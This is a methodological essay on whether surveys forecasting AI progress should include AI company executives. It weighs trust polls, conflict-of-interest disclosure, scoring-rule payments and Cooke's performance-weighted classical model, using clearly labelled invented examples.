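Polls in 2026 found little trust in the people who run AI companies. Few Americans are confident that tech company leaders will act in the public's best interests (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*, Pew Research Center). CNBC and Generation Lab polled 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 (Financial Express, *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*). Respondents were asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", and a majority distrusted each of the nine executives listed (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*).

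In May 2026 the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters about some of the same people. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports each executive's net rating, the share of voters with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. Veleonis is a consultancy that advises leaders on public opinion, so it has some interest in finding that they have a problem with it.

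| Executive | Young adults who don't trust them on AI | Net rating among voters |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 65% | −3 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 76% | −33 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 69% | −51 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 71% | −66 |

Amodei does worse than Altman in the first poll and better in the second. The respondents' ages may partly explain this, and so may the form of the question. The 65 percent who didn't trust Nadella and the 35 percent who did add up to 100, which suggests that the young adults had no way to say they didn't know. Someone who had never heard of Amodei would then probably choose "don't trust". In a net rating, people without an opinion count for neither side. An organizer therefore shouldn't use the exact percentages to decide which executive to invite.

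The polls suggest that an executive's presence won't reassure the public that a panel is acting in its interest, but neither poll was about forecasts. A person can think Altman irresponsible and still believe him when he says that AGI is close, and may worry about him more because they believe him.

The polls provide only weak support for leaving executives out. Among the young adults polled, 36 percent wanted an independent expert body to set the rules for AI, slightly fewer than the 40 percent who preferred the federal government. When voters were asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59 percent chose none or were unsure, but 83 percent also distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. Amodei has called the public's hostility to AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades and extends to governments as well as companies, according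 to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). If he is right, people may distrust an expert panel regardless of who is on it.

### Looking captured or looking uninformed

A panel that includes executives may look captured by the industry, while one that excludes them may look ignorant of what the companies are doing, or as though the organizers picked people who would give late dates. METR, the organization that tests AI systems, discovered in November 2026 that the same group can face both suspicions.

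Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so a skeptic could complain that the report was missing too much. Other critics doubted METR's independence because it depends on the company's cooperation. METR takes no money from AI companies, but some of its staff have close friends who work at them, and one of the report's authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since tightened its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer must step aside.

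Soon afterward, OpenAI published its own research on the same subject, with more data than METR's report on a rival company. Although OpenAI had an obvious stake in the subject, it found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, a more modest claim than METR's independent researchers had made. The two companies may really differ, so METR wasn't necessarily wrong, but the comparison shows that readers who judge a report only by who wrote it can miss the better evidence.

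Executives who are kept off a panel can still attack it. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton that "All of his predictions have been wrong", and called Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity unscientific. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he had been pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. Huang exaggerated, although Hinton's best-known forecast, about radiologists, was wrong in at least one respect. Huang also sells the chips that a frightened government might restrict. If he had been on a panel with Hinton, he would have found it harder to dismiss its result as the work of people who know nothing about the business.

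Different audiences seem to care about different things, though the evidence is patchy. The researchers who criticized ESPAI examined its sampling, questions and funding, and would probably want to see how an executive got onto a panel. Journalists look for a conflict, which a panel without executives gave them, or a famous name, which the September paper gave them. The public's low opinion of the executives suggests that ordinary readers would react badly to having them on a panel, if they noticed at all.

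The effect on policymakers is the hardest to judge. They can already ask Altman or Amodei for a forecast, so a panel without executives gives them something new. But an official who wants to know what the companies will do next year might find such a panel incomplete. Membership may also matter less to politicians than what the experts recommend. For example, the September paper called for international agreements to prevent destabilizing AI development, while Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI.

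None of the experiments above used AI forecasts, and neither poll asked about expert panels, so they don't show how much credibility an AI panel would gain or lose by including executives. A direct test would give people the same forecast with different descriptions of the panel behind it: one with no executives, one with 12 among 339 members, and one with 4 among 12. Researchers should measure how far people move their own estimates toward the panel's, because someone may call a panel biased and still use its number. They should also test officials, journalists, AI researchers and the public separately. If some of the forecasts came from old surveys with known results, the researchers could also check whether the panels people believed had been right.

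## What can a survey do besides include or exclude executives?

A survey can use executives' forecasts without treating them like everyone else's. The best way depends on whether the organizers worry most about a biased aggregate, losing inside information, or readers not believing the result.

### Publishing results with and without executives

The simplest option is to publish three results instead of one. The table shows made-up forecasts from a fictional panel of 45 people, including the chief executives of five AI companies. The panelists estimated the chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will complete a month-long software project without help.

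| Respondents (invented) | Number | Median | Middle half of answers | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 | 35% | 15–55% | At least half the panel, counting executives, says 35% or more |
| All without executives | 40 | 30% | 15–50% | The executives raise the median by 5 points |
| Executives alone | 5 | 80% | Withheld | These five expect much faster progress, for reasons the table can't show |

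If the organizers had excluded the executives, they would have published only the 30 percent figure. The longer table still includes that figure for readers who distrust executives, and other readers learn that five people with inside access disagree strongly with the rest. Separate reporting is therefore a good answer to distrust and to lost information, but it corrects bias only for readers who use the 30 percent figure.

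The executives may know something the other respondents don't, so the 50-point gap between the two groups isn't an estimate of bias. Scoring all three medians against outcomes would help over time. If the AI system succeeds by the deadline, the executives' median will have a Brier score of 0.04 (lower is better), and the other two will have scores of 0.42 and 0.49. If it doesn't, the executives' median will score 0.64, and the other two 0.12 and 0.09. One question proves very little, but a few dozen could show whether the executives' median deserves attention.

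Before anyone answers the survey, organizers should announce which result will be the headline, so that they can't later choose the one they prefer. Some journalists will quote the 80 percent figure even if it isn't the headline.

A group of five is also hard to keep anonymous. The median of 80 percent is one executive's exact answer, and the ends of the middle half would be two more, which is why the table withholds them. Means would reveal more. Suppose the organizers published a mean of 37.9 percent for everyone and 33.0 percent without the executives. Any reader could then work out the executives' mean:

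(45 × 37.9 − 40 × 33.0) / 5 ≈ 77 percent.

If a survey publishes a separate average for five executives, four of them could calculate the fifth's answer if they shared their own. An executive who foresees this may just repeat the company's public position. Organizers could wait to publish that average until they have ten or more executives or have combined several rounds.

### Asking everyone about their stakes

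Being an executive is only a rough indicator of financial interest, since other panelists can own AI shares too. Under a disclosure rule, every respondent would report their current and recent employers, the approximate value of any shares or options in AI companies, consulting fees and research grants, and income from groups that campaign on AI.

Murphy and colleagues record the primary affiliation of LEAP's members when they enroll, but this wouldn't show that a professor owns shares in an AI company. Their test for ties to effective altruism is broader, covering people who identify with the movement, people whose employers have had funding ties to it, and people who work on catastrophic risks. They made it broad to get an upper bound on these ties. They could define financial ties to AI companies just as broadly, then check whether giving those respondents less weight changes the results.

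Organizers could keep individual answers private and publish only totals, such as how many panelists own more than $100,000 of AI shares. They could also compare the forecasts of people who own shares with those of people who don't, which would test the effect of financial stakes more directly than comparing industry with academia. But people who expect fast progress are more likely to buy the shares, so a change in someone's forecasts after they buy or sell would be better evidence, though news about AI could prompt both the trade and the new forecast.

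Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove the bias, and readers often misjudge how much to discount a conflicted opinion. Disclosure is probably more useful to the survey's organizers, who can analyze the answers, than to readers as a warning.

### Paying for accuracy

LEAP already rewards accurate forecasts, but a reward has to compete with whatever else a respondent can gain. Suppose a survey pays $10,000 multiplied by one minus the Brier score. An executive who believes the chance of some event is 40 percent but says 60 percent loses, on average,

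$10,000 × (0.6 − 0.4)² = $400.

If the executive owns $1 billion of shares and the exaggeration raises the share price by one part in a million, the gain is $1,000. Smaller exaggerations cost even less, because the expected loss grows with the square of the exaggeration. Saying 45 percent instead of 40 costs only $25.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, worked out how to reward honest forecasts from experts who have a stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it, so an honest forecast of sunshine costs him money. An ordinary scoring rule ignores that loss. Boutilier adds a compensation payment, chosen so that the payment and the forecaster's private benefit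 together work like a proper scoring rule, under which he expects to earn the most by reporting what he believes.

To set the payment exactly, the mayor must know how much the forecaster gains from each decision. If she knows only roughly, Boutilier can bound how far the forecaster will misreport, but can't guarantee honesty. This is another argument for disclosure. But a survey organizer would struggle to value an AI executive's interest in a published forecast, and certainly couldn't afford to offset a large one.

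Organizers can more easily reduce what the executive gains by exaggerating. Boutilier's forecaster benefits only if his forecast changes the mayor's decision. On a large panel, one anonymous answer barely moves the median and is unlikely to change anybody's decision, so a modest payment for accuracy might be enough, which is a good reason to combine such payments with private answers. The combination works less well on a panel of 12, where a few answers can change the result, or when the survey reports executives' forecasts on a separate line that investors will read.

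Payment and privacy don't guarantee that an executive will take part. The median expert in LEAP's early rounds spent 44 minutes on each survey, for which the institute pays about $167. Some executives would decline, and others would delegate the questionnaire to an assistant or the communications department. A short interview about the reasoning behind the forecasts would make delegation harder, though a delegate who knows the technology well might give better forecasts than the executive.

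### Weighting people by their past accuracy

Survey organizers can judge people by their forecasts rather than their employers. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for technical risks. Researchers have used it to assess nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets.

Alongside the questions they care about, the organizers ask around ten or more test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organizers already know them or will learn them soon. For each test question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the result has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. These numbers form four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the results.

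The organizers then count how many results fell into each interval. For *N* test questions, they calculate

*T* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where *s* is the actual share of results in an interval, *p* is the expected share, and Σ means adding up the four intervals. A good match makes *T* small. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose estimates were exactly right would get a *T* at least this large by luck, using a standard statistical approximation (the chi-square distribution). A score near 1 is excellent, while a score below 0.05 would fail the usual test of significance.

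An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For one question it is

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*),

where *r* is the share of all plausible values that each interval covers. If the answer could be anything from 0 to 100, estimates of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, and estimates of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The organizers average this over the test questions.

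Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight, and the organizers choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. They use these weights to average the experts' full ranges of possible outcomes.

The next table applies the method, without a cutoff, to an invented academic and an invented executive who forecast 20 benchmark scores. The academic gives the wide ranges just described, and the executive gives the narrow ones.

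| Invented expert | Results below low estimate | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high estimate | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Academic | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 96% |
| Executive | 5 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.008 | 1.15 | 4% |

The executive's forecasts were too high and too confident, so he loses almost all his influence, whether the cause was his shares, his optimism or overconfidence. If his narrow ranges had been as well calibrated as the academic's, he would have received more than 80 percent of the weight. The method can therefore reduce bias and still use inside information, which neither exclusion nor an ordinary median can do.

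#### Does it work on new questions?

Weights that fit old questions may fail on new ones. To check for this, researchers calculate weights from some of the test questions and try them on the rest. Checking the weights against the outcomes of the main questions would be ideal, but this is rarely possible because organizers ask experts about things that nobody can easily observe.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used cross-validation to compare performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. It set the weights using 80 percent of each study's questions, tested them on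 the other 20 percent, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the better score in 42 of the 49 studies.

They did better because they gave narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on the held-back questions was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. About three-quarters of the individual experts would have failed the calibration test at the 5 percent level, so an executive who failed it would not be unusual.

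Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by shuffling the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled versions. By chance, this would happen in two or three studies. Some experts therefore appear to be better calibrated than others.

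Much of the improvement in best guesses came from combining the experts' full ranges instead of averaging their middle estimates. Averaging the middle estimates gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as those from a version of the weighted method, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the full ranges with equal weights. An organizer who doesn't want to grade the experts could therefore get most of the benefit by asking for ranges and combining them equally. The gain might be smaller for LEAP, which usually reports the median of its members' middle estimates rather than the average.

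Other researchers have found weaker results. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the question he had removed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Later researchers who checked 40 studies this way found no significant difference.

Colson and Cooke reply that this check is unfair to performance weights. In their coin-toss example, one expert gives heads an 80 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast gives tails only a 32 percent chance. Leaving out a head does the same to heads, so the omitted result always counts against the forecast. The reply is convincing about that check, but Cooke has a stake in the method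 he invented, and nearly all of the evidence comes from test questions.

#### Would test questions identify the best AI forecasters?

Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to the questions that matter if some experts did better because of something specific to the test questions. This is a serious possibility in AI. An executive who has seen an unreleased model might forecast next spring's benchmark scores accurately, then be given a large weight on questions about 2040, where having seen that model helps little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that good calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to vague, distant ones, and that no forecast of AGI has yet reached its target date. The review also finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight AI researchers should get compared with superforecasters.

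In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a small group of experts rated possible research questions and placed the validation of partly unresolved forecasts among the highest priorities. LEAP's organizers ask about both near and distant dates, so they can check whether the most accurate short-term forecasters have different long-term views from the others. That would be informative, but it wouldn't show that those views were right. Organizers could also ask someone who expects AGI by 2035 what should happen by 2028 if that forecast is on track. They could score the answer in 2028, though a correct answer still wouldn't settle the date of AGI.

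AI test questions also tend to have related answers, since one better model can raise scores on many benchmarks. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo 2026) shows that this can make well-calibrated forecasters look poorly calibrated. The calibration test treats the questions as independent, so it counts one shared surprise as many separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts failed a test that only 5 percent should fail. In three social science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 test questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

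If the 20 questions in the invented example were equivalent to only 12 independent ones, a simple version of Calleo's correction would raise the executive's calibration score from 0.008 to about 0.07 and his weight from 4 percent to about 27 percent. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can be equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones. The method could give executives too much weight after a year of unexpectedly fast AI progress, because optimists would have done well on every benchmark together, and too little after a slow year. Organizers should therefore mix benchmarks with questions about revenue, adoption, electricity use and regulation, and collect answers over several years.

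A survey should also leave out questions whose outcomes an executive can influence or already knows. This would be difficult if the executive heads a leading company.

Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* calls the method "fairly demanding" to carry out. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing a questionnaire to a large group of experts when the goal is to measure uncertainty, and prefer individual interviews or supervised meetings. ESPAI has thousands of respondents, so it is a poor candidate. LEAP could apply a version of the method to questions that have already resolved, using the low, middle and high estimates it collects. But the method would be most useful on a panel of a dozen people, where four executives can change the result a lot and the organizers have time to interview everyone.

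### Asking staff or people who have left

Organizers who mainly want technical knowledge can instead ask the people who train and test the models. They may know more than the chief executive about why a model fails, but they are less likely to know the company's spending plans or release dates. They would therefore be better substitutes for an executive on benchmark questions than on questions about the company's intentions.

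Staff may also own shares or have to skip questions because of confidentiality. People who have recently left a company may speak more freely, but they can have the same two problems. Some left because they were disillusioned or alarmed, so including them adds a selection effect.

Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. At the pace Anthropic has described, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows eightfold in a year. Someone who left last autumn may still understand how the company chooses its research projects, but no longer knows what its best model can do. Organizers should record when each person left and ask them mostly about things that change slowly.

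### Using executives' reasons without their numbers

A survey can also collect evidence from executives while leaving their forecasts out of the aggregate, much as the cancer agency lets invited specialists contribute knowledge but not vote. Before a round, the organizers could ask each company for evidence that bears on the questions, then give it to the panelists. This would keep some of the information that exclusion loses, and readers couldn't complain that an executive's forecast had moved the result.

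But an executive could still influence the panel by choosing flattering evidence. To limit this, organizers could send every company the same questions each round, such as how often staff had to take over from an AI system and how many long tasks it failed. Missing answers would then be visible. Companies would probably refuse to answer the questions that mattered most to their competitors, and outsiders couldn't verify all the answers they did give.

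LEAP already collects written reasons and awards prizes for the best ones, using both human and AI judges. Organizers could test whether executives' reasons help by showing them to a randomly chosen half of the panel. If that half forecast more accurately than the other on questions that resolved within a year, the reasons would have helped. If its forecasts changed without becoming more accurate, the executives would have persuaded panelists without informing them, and organizers could use the other half's forecasts as the main result. On questions about 2040, organizers would see how much the reasons had changed the forecasts long before they could tell whether the changes had made them more accurate.
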